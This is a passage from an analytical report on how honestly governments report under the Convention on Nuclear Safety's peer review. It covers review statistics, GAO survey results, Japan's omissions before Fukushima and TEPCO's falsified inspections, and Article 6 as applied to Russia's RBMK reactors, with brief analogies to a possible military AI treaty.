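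The danger at Bushehr has since grown. Reuters (2026) reported on 6 April that Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, had told the IAEA's director general in a letter that attackers had targeted the plant four times. The latest attack, two days earlier, had killed a member of the security staff. When the review meeting opened on 13 April, there was no Iranian report to question. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar, which lie across the Gulf from Iran, all filed their reports late and asked no written questions. They might have taken more interest if the review had covered Bushehr, the reactor they have most reason to worry about.

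### Questions, answers and findings

Parties put 5,481 written questions to one another before the 2026 meeting. They answered 5,246 on time and 156 late, and left 79 unanswered. Thirty-three parties asked nothing, and the other 65 asked an average of 84 questions each. An IAEA official told GAO that parties had prepared more than 4,000 questions for the 2008 meeting and answered almost all of them. The total has grown because there are more parties, while the number of questions per report has barely changed, from about 65 in 2008 to 64 in 2026.

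Bangladesh, Lebanon and Tunisia were the only parties that did not answer the questions they received. Lebanon and Tunisia have no plants and had not filed reports either. Bangladesh's failure to answer is more worrying because it was building its first nuclear power plant. It filed its report on time and gave a presentation, and its delegates may have dealt with some of the questions in the session. Its officials may also have been short of time. But written answers are especially useful from a country at this stage, because weaknesses are easier to correct before a reactor starts.

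Governments answered almost 99 percent of the questions, which is good evidence that they take the procedure seriously. The rate is much weaker evidence of candour, because it includes evasive answers. If a reviewer asked whether a plant's emergency generators would survive a flood, and the government replied that the generators comply with national regulations, the secretariat would record the question as answered.

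The oral part of the review was also uneven. Most, but not all, of the parties that presented in 2026 received questions from the floor. The parties still described the discussions as lively and frank, much as they had in earlier summaries.

The country groups' findings are harder to interpret, because many of the challenges they identify describe difficult work ahead and are not criticism. In 2026 the groups recorded 229 favourable findings, made up of good practices and areas of good performance, and 221 challenges and suggestions. Suggestions are a better guide to how critical the groups were. On average, the groups made fewer than one suggestion for each of the 79 parties that gave a presentation, and about four favourable findings for every suggestion.

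These proportions could mean that most reactors are in good order, or that delegates are reluctant to criticize each other. The need for consensus also keeps the number of suggestions down. More suggestions would not prove that reports had become more honest, since reviewers might have become stricter about faults that parties had always admitted. To infer anything about honesty from the totals, an outsider would need to know how many faults each party reported itself and how many its reviewers found.

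### How many reports the public could read

If a report is public, engineers, journalists and local residents can compare it with what they know about a plant. GAO counted how many parties published their reports for the first four review meetings.

| Review meeting | Parties due to report | Reports on the IAEA's public website | Sets of answers on the public website | Reports on the members-only website |
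|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 46 | 23 | 3 | 17 |
| 2002 | 53 | 28 | 11 | 22 |
| 2005 | 55 | 30 | 6 | 57 |
| 2008 | 60 | 26 | 5 | 61 |

The share of reports open to the public rose from half in 1999 to 55 percent in 2005, then fell to 43 percent in 2008. Argentina, Belgium, Bulgaria, Ireland, Japan, Latvia, Slovakia and South Korea had all posted their reports in 2005 and did not do so in 2008. Estonia, India and Pakistan posted theirs for the first time. Meanwhile, almost every party had begun to share its report on the members-only website, so a government that kept its report from the public was still showing it to its peers. (The numbers there slightly exceed the number of reports due, presumably because some new parties filed before they had to.)

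A missing report need not mean that a government was hiding something. The United States had published all its answers on its own regulator's website but had put none on the IAEA's public site since 2002. GAO staff pointed this out to the regulator on 15 March 2010, and the answers were on the IAEA's site two days later. Other governments may also have published their documents on national websites or forgotten to tell the IAEA that it could post them.

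The IAEA's rule at the time made such neglect easy, because a report stayed off the public website until the government that wrote it agreed to publication. In December 2010 a secretariat official reminded all the parties that they could agree. Since 2017 the IAEA has published reports by default, unless a government asks to keep its report secret.

By the time of the 2026 meeting, 12 parties had put their reports on the IAEA's website without waiting for the 90-day period to end. Six had large or long-established nuclear programmes (Argentina, Canada, the Czech Republic, France, Slovakia and Switzerland), and the rest included Italy, which has closed its plants, and Malta, which never had any. The 12 can't be compared with the 26 of 2008, because governments no longer need to act for their reports to become public. The number of parties that object would be a better measure of secrecy.

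### What the parties told the US auditors

GAO ran its survey from October to December 2009. It invited 64 parties, and 32 completed the questionnaire. It also interviewed officials from 17 parties, 9 of which had answered the survey, so it obtained the views of 40 parties. To encourage frankness, it promised not to identify any respondent, and the senator who had asked for the study agreed in writing not to request individual answers.

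GAO compared the parties that answered with those that did not and considered the two groups well balanced, but its figures suggest that countries with reactors were nearly twice as likely to answer. Responses came from 19 of the 29 parties it listed as having operating reactors and 13 of the other 35. This makes the survey more informative about the governments whose reports matter most, but most respondents were judging a process that examined their own reactors.

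The table shows how effective respondents to the questionnaire thought peer review was at encouraging various qualities in national reports. GAO published the answers in a supplement to its report.

| Peer review encourages | Very effective | Somewhat effective | Neither effective nor ineffective | Somewhat ineffective | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A comprehensive overview of the nuclear programme | 17 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
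| Descriptions and acknowledgement of problems | 13 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Detailed descriptions of measures to strengthen safety | 12 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Evidence of learning from earlier reviews | 10 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Enough technical detail to understand specific safety concerns | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Greater accuracy | 8 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Thirty of the 32 respondents thought that peer review encouraged governments to acknowledge problems, and 26 thought that it encouraged accuracy. But only eight called it very effective at making reports more accurate, fewer than for any other quality on the list. In 1999, just before the first review meeting, GAO had warned that it was unclear whether the reports would contain enough information. A decade later, ten respondents saw no effect from peer review on the reports' technical detail. Without that detail, a foreign specialist cannot tell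 whether a government that admits it needs to modernise its cooling systems has a trivial problem or an urgent one.

The wording of the question makes the answers weaker evidence of honesty than they first appear. A process can encourage accuracy without producing an accurate report. GAO also asked for "overall impressions" of how the Convention had influenced the majority of parties, so an official who was certain that three countries were concealing faults could still have given the process the highest rating. Nor could officials' impressions reflect omissions they never noticed, which are the failures that matter most.

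Respondents also had an interest in a favourable result, because they were largely the governments that wrote the reports. Their officials may not have wanted to tell an American auditor that a process they had spent a decade on did not work. Anonymity gave them less reason to worry about offending other governments, but it did not remove their interest in the result.

Fifteen months after the survey closed, three Japanese reactors melted down at Fukushima, which provides a test of these opinions. The answers are anonymous, but Japan must have taken part. The respondents ran 404 of the parties' 431 reactors, which leaves only 27 for those that did not answer, and Japan alone had 54. The respondents therefore included the government whose safety system was about to fail, along with others that had had the chance to read and question its reports at four review meetings. None of the 32 rated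 peer review as ineffective at encouraging accuracy or the acknowledgement of problems.

The interviews produced more concrete evidence. Representatives of China and Pakistan, which were both expanding their nuclear programmes at the time, told GAO that the Convention had helped lead their countries to make their nuclear regulators more independent and effective. The officials had some reason to praise the treaty, and GAO did not describe which laws or powers had changed. Even if they were right, their statements are better evidence that the Convention improves safety than that it makes governments report honestly, because a government can strengthen its regulator and still submit a selective report.

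Other officials gave similar examples. Russia and Finland had been developing a system to help their plant operators communicate, after contacts that began at review meetings. A Ukrainian official thought that the Convention had made other countries more aware of the problems of Ukraine's ageing Soviet-designed reactors. This view is unsurprising, since Ukraine stood to gain foreign help by describing those problems. The United States, in response to questions about its 2008 report, agreed to discuss with state governments and plant operators whether to adopt stricter radiation protection standards. These questions affected a rich country that wanted no aid, though they produced only a commitment to talk.

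### Whether secrecy makes reports franker

The debates are confidential so that delegates will speak frankly. Most of the parties GAO surveyed or interviewed considered confidentiality critical to peer review, and some officials said it had made their own countries' national reports more comprehensive.

In GAO's survey, 23 of the 32 respondents opposed letting the public observe review meetings, 12 of them definitely, and only 6 were in favour. But 27 wanted the public to receive more information about the results, so their objection was to the public watching the discussion rather than to sharing information with the public.

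Most respondents also thought that the reports had improved over the previous ten years. Eight told GAO that the quality of most parties' reports had improved significantly, and 16 said it had improved somewhat. Three saw no change, five did not know, and none thought that quality had declined. This is consistent with the argument for confidentiality but is weak evidence for it, because the debates had been confidential from the start. Practice and fuller guidelines could have produced the same improvement. Confidentiality also spares governments embarrassment, so they have a reason to like it whether or not it makes them more candid.

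The practice of a few countries casts some doubt on the argument. Slovenia and Switzerland posted their answers on the IAEA's public website for all four of the first review meetings, Canada and the United Kingdom did so from the second, and the United States put its answers on its own regulator's website. Three of these countries had large nuclear programmes, and they kept taking part knowing that anyone could read their answers. Nobody outside the process can check whether these answers were blander than other countries', because most of the others are secret. Publication may also be easy for governments with little to hide, while those with the worst reactors may need privacy before they will talk about them.

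The case for openness is that public knowledge puts pressure on a government to keep its promises. Experts on other treaties that depend on peer review had made this point to GAO in the 1990s, and it was one reason GAO recommended making more reports and answers public. The State Department replied that many parties had strong concerns about the confidentiality of information on their plants. GAO accepted that the discussions should stay private but thought even gradual progress on publishing the documents was worthwhile.

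Since then the parties have opened the start and end of their review meetings to outsiders. French officials suggested in 2009 letting the media attend the opening and closing sessions. In 2026 journalists could attend the opening session and the adoption of the summary report, and the secretariat webcast both. A Norwegian official suggested that some non-governmental organisations should observe the review meetings, but that has had less effect, and the country groups are still closed to outsiders.

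National reports are now public by default but the debates remain secret, so a cautious government has reason to save its frankest statements for the debates. An outsider who reads only the reports may therefore underestimate how candid some governments are with their peers. But a party that left a fault out of its report can also claim that it discussed the fault openly in the debates in Vienna, and the public cannot check.

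### The failed attempt to introduce performance metrics

Half of the survey's respondents thought the lack of performance metrics limited the Convention's usefulness. These metrics would be figures that every party reports in the same way, such as how often its reactors have unplanned automatic shutdowns. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, to which every organisation running a nuclear power plant belongs, already published such figures in 11 areas. GAO thought the parties could use them as benchmarks and recommended that the US government promote the idea.

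Metrics would make some kinds of dishonesty harder. If a government has to report unplanned shutdowns every three years, reviewers can see whether the number is rising, and in some countries they can compare it with public data on electricity generation. They can also notice a figure missing from a standard table much more easily than a fault left out of 150 pages of prose.

The State Department doubted that the parties could agree on figures that would mean the same thing in so many different nuclear programmes. An operator under pressure to report few shutdowns might also keep a reactor running when it ought to stop. Severe accidents are too rare for a yearly count to reveal much about them. Good figures could give reviewers false confidence, because a plant with an excellent shutdown record can still have flood defences that are far too low.

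A quarter of respondents told GAO that they already used metrics to measure progress towards the Convention's goals. Some of them counted qualitative comparisons as metrics, such as comparing their work with the results of IAEA review missions or with their responses to other parties' questions. These comparisons can reveal a weak regulator or a missing procedure, which a count of shutdowns cannot, but they depend on what the visiting experts noticed and on the government's account of what it did next.

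The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the recommendation. In a letter to Congress, NRC (2010) promised to propose that national reports include extra information to help measure progress, and noted that the other parties would have to agree. The United States submitted a proposal for the April 2011 review meeting. According to GAO, the working group that was supposed to consider such proposals spent all its time on the Fukushima accident, which had happened only weeks before the meeting.

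The United States did not resubmit its metrics proposal to the special meeting of 2012 because it did not consider metrics directly relevant to the meeting's subject, the lessons of Fukushima. Another country proposed something similar that year but failed to win consensus. In 2013 American officials took part in four sessions of a new working group on effectiveness and transparency, but the group left metrics off its list of topics for the 2014 review meeting, and the parties did not discuss them there. GAO still closed its recommendation as implemented because US officials had tried. The decisions listed in the parties' 2026 summary do not introduce metrics either.

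Half of the respondents thought the change would address a real limitation, but it failed without a recorded vote against it. Under the consensus rule, a few reluctant governments can block a reform, and a crowded agenda can delay it for years. A treaty on military AI that relied on later meetings to add measurable standards could have the same difficulty, and its parties would have stronger reasons to keep the figures secret.

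No survey comparable to the one from 2009 seems to have followed Fukushima. In April 2026 the parties asked the presidency of the tenth meeting to conduct a survey on how well the Convention's processes work, but no results have appeared. It focuses on the changes made in the latest review cycle, which included random country groups and shorter sessions. Respondents could say whether the new arrangements gave them enough time to question a report, but they would still be poorly placed to say what the report had left out.

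## Japan's reports before Fukushima and what visiting reviewers found

Japan is the hardest test of whether the Convention's reports are honest, because it could not expect aid in return for admitting faults. It still had strong reasons to avoid an accident, since it had frequent earthquakes and got about 29 percent of its electricity from nuclear plants. Its government filed its fifth national report, *National Report of Japan for the Fifth Review Meeting*, in September 2010. Six months later a tsunami caused the meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Two inquiries, one set up by the Diet (Japan's parliament) and one by the government, then examined what had gone wrong, so outsiders can compare what Japan told the other parties with what its officials knew at the time.

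The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), Japan's regulator, wrote the report with help from several ministries and the Federation of Electric Power Companies. Parts of it were frank. NISA described a July 2007 earthquake that shook one reactor at the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant more than three times as hard as its designers had assumed. The operator later found 3,600 deviations from the plant's required condition, 85 of them important for safety, and a bent door had kept staff out of the emergency response room. Japan risked little by admitting these problems, though, because the IAEA had already sent three missions to study the damage.

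Where the report differs from what the inquiries later found, NISA may have written something it knew to be untrue, left out something it knew, or made a sincere mistake that foreign specialists shared. In the last case, more candour would not have helped.

### A regulator inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power

NISA was part of the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which promoted nuclear power and was itself part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. NISA disclosed this arrangement to the other parties in the report, with a chart. It argued that regulation was still effectively separate from promotion because it made its decisions without involving the energy agency, and because the Nuclear Safety Commission, a body of five experts under the Cabinet Office, checked its work.

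The two inquiries disagreed about whether NISA was independent. The Diet's commission, in a passage Čavoški quotes, called the regulator's independence "a mockery". But *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* (2012), a chapter of the final report by the government's Investigation Committee, accepted that the Nuclear Safety Commission's checks made NISA independent in practice. Since the inquiries could not agree, NISA's claim looks more like a favourable opinion than a falsehood. However, NISA also had facts to hide. Čavoški cites press reports from 2011 that it had asked power companies to arrange pro-nuclear questions at government seminars.

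NISA's claim to the other parties that it had enough people and money is harder to defend. In November 2009 it asked the IAEA to postpone a follow-up visit and gave its growing workload as one of two reasons. According to the Investigation Committee, NISA had been so busy with accidents and scandals since 2001 that it had neglected long-term problems, and the ministry moved many NISA officials to other jobs every two or three years.

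One study group on the use of risk analysis in regulation had suspended its work from November 2006 to September 2010. In the report, NISA described the use of such analysis as "continuously under consideration". This is close to false, although NISA could have pointed out that its inspectors had begun to use some risk information in January 2009.

### What NISA left out about tsunamis

NISA did not mention tsunamis in its account of Article 17, on the siting of plants. It wrote that applicants had to assess weather, soil, water and earthquakes, and that the most important equipment had to withstand the most severe natural conditions anticipated. Article 17 also requires parties to re-evaluate existing sites. The only result NISA reported was that Japanese plants occupied large areas, so changes in the surrounding population and land use were unlikely to affect them.

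When the government licensed Fukushima Daiichi in 1966, the design assumed a tsunami of 3.1 metres. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the plant, later raised the figure to 5.7 metres. The tsunami of March 2011 was 14 to 15 metres high.

Underestimating how large an earthquake could be was an honest mistake. Seismologists told the Investigation Committee that almost nobody had expected a magnitude 9 earthquake in that part of the Pacific. Many believed that such earthquakes happened only where a young tectonic plate was sliding under another, as off Chile and Alaska. Reviewers from other countries could not have been expected to catch the error.

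Opinion on tsunamis was more divided. In July 2002 a government research body warned that an earthquake capable of causing a large tsunami could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. Some seismologists agreed, while others thought only certain stretches were dangerous. In 2006 a government disaster panel left the scenario out of its plans because no such earthquake was on record off Fukushima. TEPCO put the chance of a tsunami above the design height at about 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 250 over 40 years, and did not consider the risk high.

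Čavoški reports that TEPCO reassessed the tsunami risk and concluded that the plant ought to be able to withstand a tsunami of more than 15 metres, but did not strengthen its defences. NISA received results from TEPCO's tsunami studies in September 2009, a year before NISA filed the national report, but gave the company no specific instructions.

NISA also knew that its safety re-evaluation had not yet covered tsunamis. After Japan revised its earthquake guidelines in 2006, NISA told operators to re-evaluate every plant. The interim results covered ground shaking and the main buildings, and operators were to cover tsunamis in their final reports. For Fukushima Daiichi, according to the Diet's commission, the interim report covered only the reactor building and seven other pieces of important safety equipment. In the national report, NISA wrote that the re-evaluation was progressing steadily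 and that the authorities had finished reviewing results, some of them interim, for 11 installations. NISA did not explain that the tsunami assessment was still to come.

This knowing omission mattered because a foreign specialist who learned that Japan had not yet rechecked its coastal plants for tsunamis would have had an obvious reason to ask about it. The answer might not have alarmed anyone, though, because foreign experts respected Japanese work on the subject. Japanese specialists played a leading part in rewriting the IAEA's guide to flood hazards, and the agency adopted part of a method that Japanese engineers used to estimate tsunami heights. The 2010 draft of the guide also recommended waterproofing as a second defence behind sea walls, but the NISA staff involved ignored that advice.

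### The accident that Japan called inconceivable

In a severe accident, the reactor core suffers more damage than the plant's designers allowed for. NISA wrote in the national report that Japan's layers of protection made such an accident "technologically inconceivable". It said the operators' emergency preparations, such as extra ways to inject water and share power between reactors, were meant to reduce an already low risk.

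NISA did disclose two important limits of these preparations. Operators had made them voluntarily, and the risk studies behind them covered only "internal events", meaning failures that begin inside the plant, such as a burst pipe. A careful reader could have inferred that the studies left out earthquakes and floods, but NISA did not say so or mention that people inside the Japanese system had already identified the omission as a weakness.

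In March 2007 a Japanese panel compared Japan's practice with a draft IAEA guide on severe accidents. It noted that the guide covered fires, earthquakes and floods, which Japan's preparations did not. Japan sent comments on the draft in 2007 and again in 2008, but did not mention this difference either time. The IAEA published the guide in 2009.

The same problem came up when the Nuclear Safety Commission reviewed the emergency plans for a new reactor at Tomari, in northern Japan. Outside experts advised the Commission that future plans would have to allow for large earthquakes and other external events. The Commission decided on the plans in January 2009. NISA wrote in the national report that the Commission had found them reasonable, but left out the experts' advice.

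In April 2010 a panel run by NISA and its technical support organisation warned that emergency equipment might not work after an earthquake, because no rule required it to withstand one. NISA generally used information up to the end of March 2010 in the national report, which may excuse it for leaving out this last warning, but not the earlier ones.

Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's director general, told the Investigation Committee that one reason for this reticence was that officials found it very hard to discuss accident risks with people who lived near the plants. If residents asked whether a plant was safe, officials answered that of course it was. The national report may have been less frank because NISA published it on its website, where the same residents could read it.

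But fear of the public cannot be the whole explanation, because NISA was no more open about the difference when Japan sent its comments to the IAEA. Atsuyuki Suzuki, who chaired the Nuclear Safety Commission when it reviewed Tomari, told the inquiry that dealing seriously with severe accidents would have been a "monumental task". Admitting the problem would have made that work harder to put off.

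### What the reviewers had asked for in 2008

In the 2010 report NISA listed seven challenges from the previous review meeting, with its response to each. This gives outsiders some idea of what happened in Japan's country group, although Japan may have proposed some of the challenges itself. They concerned:

- acting on advice from an IAEA mission in 2007
- re-evaluating earthquake safety
- assessing Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after the 2007 earthquake
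- reforming inspections, with attention to ageing and past falsified data
- improving periodic safety reviews and considering "back-fitting"
- making more use of risk analysis
- reducing workers' radiation doses

None of the seven mentions tsunamis, but the request about back-fitting came close to the problem. Back-fitting means making old plants meet new standards, and the Fukushima Daiichi plant dated from 1971. NISA answered that the periodic reviews did not cover a plant's design. It added that Japan had no back-fitting system because its plants had ample safety margins, but that it reassessed safety when important new design knowledge emerged.

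The review had identified a weakness, and Japan had openly declined to correct it. The other parties could only raise it again at the next meeting, which took place after the accident.

### TEPCO's falsified inspection records

A regulator cannot report faults that operators hide from it. In 2000 the ministry received information that TEPCO had falsified records of its own inspections of its reactors. NISA opened in January 2001 and took over the inquiry, but did not make the matter public until 29 August 2002. Čavoški attributes part of the delay to missing records, which had not been kept beyond a certain period, but still questions why NISA took so long.

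According to TEPCO's own later account, inspectors had found cracks in a core shroud, the steel cylinder that surrounds a reactor's fuel and directs the cooling water. The cracks appeared in the English version of the inspection report but not in the Japanese version. Before ministry officials checked the records, TEPCO asked for the passage to be removed from the English version so that the two would match. It also took steps to keep the officials from noticing the cracks when they examined the old shroud after its replacement. A 1994 inspection at another reactor found cracks almost all the way around the shroud, and TEPCO left these out of the Japanese report as well.

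According to The Japan Times' *Koizumi, Hiranuma blast Tepco over alleged nuclear hazard coverup* (2002), officials were concerned that eight reactors might still have cracked parts. NISA believed the cracks would not seriously affect safety and let the reactors keep running.

TEPCO had also faked leak tests on a reactor's containment at Fukushima Daiichi in 1991 and 1992. Čavoški notes that government inspectors attended the tests. The deception came out in 2002, and NISA ordered a one-year suspension.

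TEPCO (2004) blamed the misconduct partly on its nuclear division, which it described as a closed circle of engineers who resisted checks by the rest of the company. Dawn later reported that TEPCO had also falsified cooling-water data at Fukushima Daiichi in the late 1980s. In 1992 it had faked the operation of an emergency cooling pump at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa after the pump failed during a government inspection.

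Japan filed its second national report in October 2001, while NISA was still investigating. NISA can hardly have described in it a case that it kept from the public for another ten months. The next one, the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Third Review Meeting* (2004), was much more open. It is Čavoški's source for the fact that the ministry had known of the allegations since 2000. (Čavoški dates the report to 2001, but the government issued it in August 2004.)

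In that report the government blamed the scandal on unclear rules for operators' own inspections, the lack of a standard for acceptable cracks, and weak penalties. Čavoški reads this as an attempt to excuse the regulator, but it also admitted that the government's own rules had been poor. Officials had known about the problem earlier, but Japan reported it, fairly candidly, only after it became public. By 2010 Japan wrote little about the scandal in the report's sections on enforcement and inspection.

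The scandal also made the regulator more careful about records but, unexpectedly, less familiar with how a major accident might happen. To restore trust, NISA made operators' ten-yearly safety reviews a legal requirement and had its inspectors check that operators followed the right procedures. At the same time, it stopped evaluating the risk studies and severe-accident plans that operators had previously submitted with these reviews. Shunsuke Kondo, who chaired the committee that recommended the legal change, told the government inquiry that NISA officials had been completely preoccupied with the credibility of regulation.

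### What visiting experts saw

On-site reviewers can examine things that a government leaves out of its national report. Japan received three kinds of on-site review from abroad. The IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines a country's regulator, and its Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) examines how a plant is run. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) organises reviews among the companies that run nuclear plants. According to the IAEA (2007), the parties to the Convention discussed the idea of the IRRS at their 2005 review meeting and recognised the value of such missions.

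| Review | Who starts it | What reviewers see | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention peer review | Every party must take part | The national report, written answers and a presentation | The other parties |
| IRRS | The government invites the IAEA | A self-assessment, answers to a questionnaire and interviews; in Japan, also one plant inspection | The government; Japan put the report on a ministry website |
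| OSART | In Japan, the operator asks through the regulator | The plant at work, for about two and a half weeks | The operator; TEPCO and Kansai Electric published theirs |
| WANO | The operator agrees to a review by other operators | Work on site and conversations with staff, or the management of a head office | The operator; TEPCO gave its employees a digest |

An IRRS team visited Japan from 25 to 30 June 2007. It praised the country's legal framework and found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, but suggested that the law could make this clearer. It recommended that Japan clarify how NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission divided their work, especially in writing safety guides. It also suggested that NISA reconsider how often it rotated staff, because two or three years in a post was too short to build expertise.

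The reviewers had noticed some of the weaknesses in staffing and organisation that the inquiries later criticised. They did not assess Japan against the IAEA's requirements for emergency preparedness, although similar missions did so in eight other countries, including Britain, France and the United States. Emergency response was one of Japan's worst failures in 2011.

NISA presented the results selectively. In the 2010 national report, it reproduced the mission's three favourable main findings. It mentioned that the team had also made recommendations but gave only a web address for the full report, so other parties had to look there for the criticism of NISA. By contrast, it printed every recommendation from an OSART visit to a power company's plant at Mihama, including advice on access to the control room and the handling of flammable materials.

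Citing the Government of Japan's *National Report of Japan for the Second Extraordinary Meeting* (2012), Čavoški notes that Japan did not act on the IAEA's advice about the regulator before the accident. A follow-up mission would have exposed the lack of progress. NISA invited one for February 2010, held a preparatory meeting in September 2009 and then asked for a postponement. In the national report, NISA explained that the visit would be more useful after it had carried out a reform plan. But one official admitted to the Investigation Committee that NISA had been unprepared and had made no progress on some points. NISA did not send a new invitation before the accident. Spain, which had received its first mission a year after Japan, had arranged a follow-up for January 2011.

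Following the advice would probably not have prevented the accident. The team had asked for a clearer statement of NISA's independence, not for its removal from the ministry. Japan made the larger change only in September 2012, when a new Nuclear Regulation Authority under the Ministry of the Environment replaced both NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission.

OSART teams visited five Japanese plants between 1988 and 2009: Takahama, Fukushima Daini, Hamaoka, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa and Mihama. None went to Fukushima Daiichi. Even if one had, it would have concentrated on matters such as training, maintenance, radiation protection and emergency planning, and might not have asked whether the sea wall was high enough.

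Such teams are also not there to uncover old frauds. In November 2004, an IAEA team spent 17 days at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, where TEPCO had faked the pump test twelve years earlier, and praised the plant's determination to improve safety.

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) came closest to criticising TEPCO, which operated the Fukushima plant. In 2008 a WANO team from six countries reviewed the management of TEPCO's head office. It found that employees did not share a common understanding of safety culture, meaning the habit of putting safety first and questioning whether existing safety is good enough. It also found human errors that better training might have prevented. TEPCO adopted seven principles of safety culture, distributed a booklet about them and invited the reviewers back.

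In October 2010 the reviewers gave TEPCO's work on safety culture the top mark, which meant that the company had solved the problems or would soon do so. The reviewers' leader also said that progress seemed slow and that the company needed to set priorities. TEPCO had not raised its sea defences at Fukushima when its reactors there melted down five months later.

On-site reviews therefore gave a better picture of how NISA and TEPCO worked than the national report did. They did not reveal the tsunami hazard, partly because the host could influence where reviewers went, what they examined and when they returned. After the accident, the IAEA sent experts to examine that hazard, and they concluded that Japan had underestimated it at several sites and had too few layers of protection against it.

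### Did Japan breach the Convention?

Čavoški argues that Japan breached the Convention. Because the Convention's articles are vague, Čavoški uses the IAEA's safety standards to work out what "appropriate steps" should mean. By those standards, Japan's regulator was not properly separate from the promoters of nuclear power. The authorities had also failed to reassess the site properly or to ensure enough protection against extreme events, and the emergency plans had not worked. Čavoški adds that a state must exercise due diligence, which includes enforcing its rules on private companies such as TEPCO. On this view, Japan was legally responsible for the failures even though it did not run the plant.

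The case for a breach is weakest where it relies on the IAEA standards, since the parties had chosen not to make them binding. Japan could also reply that no reviewing state had identified the danger. The 2008 challenges and the IAEA's 2007 judgement that NISA was effectively independent both support this reply. If foreign specialists with no interest in protecting TEPCO saw no breach, it seems harsh to find one with hindsight.

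The reply that the reviewers did not know either works for the earthquake's magnitude, which surprised almost everyone. It is much less convincing for the tsunami defences and the emergency plans, because NISA knew more than the reviewers did. Japan's national report left out the fact that the tsunami checks were unfinished and that experts had advised the country to plan for external events, so the government cannot fairly rely on ignorance that it helped to cause.

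No state tried to hold Japan legally responsible. Čavoški suggests that governments with their own nuclear plants were reluctant to set a precedent that others could use against them.

Japan's experience shows that a shared interest in avoiding accidents does not always produce honest reports. Few governments had more to lose from a nuclear accident, yet NISA left weaknesses it knew about out of its reports. One case cannot show how common such omissions are. Japanese officials had often assured local residents that plants were safe, which made it unusually awkward to admit problems later. Governments without that history may be franker.

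Japan's reporting changed quickly after the accident. In June 2011 the government sent the IAEA a 750-page account in which it said a "fundamental revision" of its nuclear safety preparations was inevitable (Claims Journal, 2011). In the 2010 national report, NISA had written that Japan did not need to consult neighbouring countries about siting because its plants were too far away to affect them. In the 2012 report, the government admitted that it had not always told neighbouring countries in advance about radioactive water going into the sea.

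## Unsafe reactors that the Convention did not close

Japan told the other parties in 2010 that it had no system for making old reactors meet new standards. Article 6 of the Convention requires a party to improve its old reactors or, if it cannot, plan to shut them down. This is the closest the Convention comes to a restraint obligation, because it is the only article under which a state might have to give up a plant it wants to keep.

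### How Article 6 works

Article 6 covers plants that already existed when the Convention took effect for a party. The party must review their safety as soon as possible and, where necessary, urgently make "all reasonably practicable improvements". If "such upgrading cannot be achieved", plans "should be implemented" to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible. In timing the shutdown, the party may consider the whole energy context, possible alternatives, and the social, environmental and economic impact.

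Under the article, a party "shall" review and improve its plants but only "should" implement plans to close them. In a treaty, "should" normally marks a recommendation rather than a requirement. In its letter in the U.S. Senate papers, the State Department paraphrased the closure clause as saying that a party "must" implement such plans, which is stronger than the text.

A government can also avoid triggering the closure clause, because the Convention does not say how safe an upgraded plant has to be. If "such upgrading" just means making the reasonably practicable improvements, every government can achieve it, since an improvement it can't make is not practicable. The clause can require closure only if upgrading means reaching a minimum level of safety, and each government chooses that level for itself.

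Suppose a country has a forty-year-old reactor with no containment building. Its engineers install better shutdown systems, but a containment would cost more than the plant is worth, so the government decides that building one is not reasonably practicable. It can then report that it has done everything Article 6 requires. Even if the government accepted that the reactor had to close, it could run it for another fifteen years on the grounds that the region has no other source of power. Other parties can question these decisions at a review meeting but cannot overrule them.

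A similar clause for military AI would tell a state to repair a faulty weapon or plan to withdraw it, taking the whole defence context into account. An air force with an unreliable anti-radar drone could answer that it has nothing else to use until the next model arrives. Foreign reviewers would have little to check that claim against, whereas they can check a claim about electricity supply against public statistics.

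### Russia's Chernobyl-type reactors

The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl was an RBMK, a Soviet design that uses graphite to sustain the chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. In 2010, more than 13 years after the Convention took effect, Russia still ran 11 of them, according to GAO. Western safety experts considered them the riskiest reactors in operation because of flaws in the basic design, including the lack of a containment structure. Russian regulators told GAO that all 11 had received adequate upgrades and would keep running for the foreseeable future.

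Seven RBMK reactors were still in service in 2026: three at Smolensk, two at Leningrad and two at Kursk. Russia had retired the two oldest units at Leningrad and the two oldest at Kursk. The World Nuclear Association expects the remaining seven to close by the mid-2030s (*Russia*, 2026). The licence for Smolensk 1 expires in 2027, and those for Leningrad 3 and 4 and Kursk 4 expire in 2030. The other two Smolensk units are licensed to run until 2030 and 2034, according to World Nuclear News' *Extension granted for Smolensk unit 2*.

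Some of these dates are recent extensions, and more may follow. *Russia Extends Leningrad-4 Nuclear Plant Operating Licence For Five Years* (Kraev, 2026) reported in January that the Russian regulator had cleared Leningrad-4 to run for up to 50 years, compared with an original design life of about 30. The decision came three months before the Convention's tenth review meeting. In August the director of the Kursk plant said the plant was preparing to seek another five years for unit 4, which could make that unit the longest-serving RBMK of its class (Telyashev, 2026, *Директор Курской АЭС назвал срок продления работы 4-го энергоблока*).

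Russia is phasing out its RBMKs on a timetable set by their age and the arrival of replacements. The first of the new reactors at Kursk entered commercial operation in May 2026, and two more are under construction at Leningrad. Article 6 allows this, because a government may consider its energy supply when deciding how quickly to close a plant.

Russia argues that the reactors have changed since 1986. *Safety of RBMK units at Kursk NPP increased 100 times* (www1.ru, 2026) reports that they now have passive safety systems that still work if a single component fails. No RBMK has had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl since. But a hundredfold improvement on a very dangerous starting point does not show how the reactors compare with modern ones, and better safety systems do not replace the missing containment. The other parties can ask about this every three years, but Russia can give the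 same answer each time.

### The eight reactors that closed

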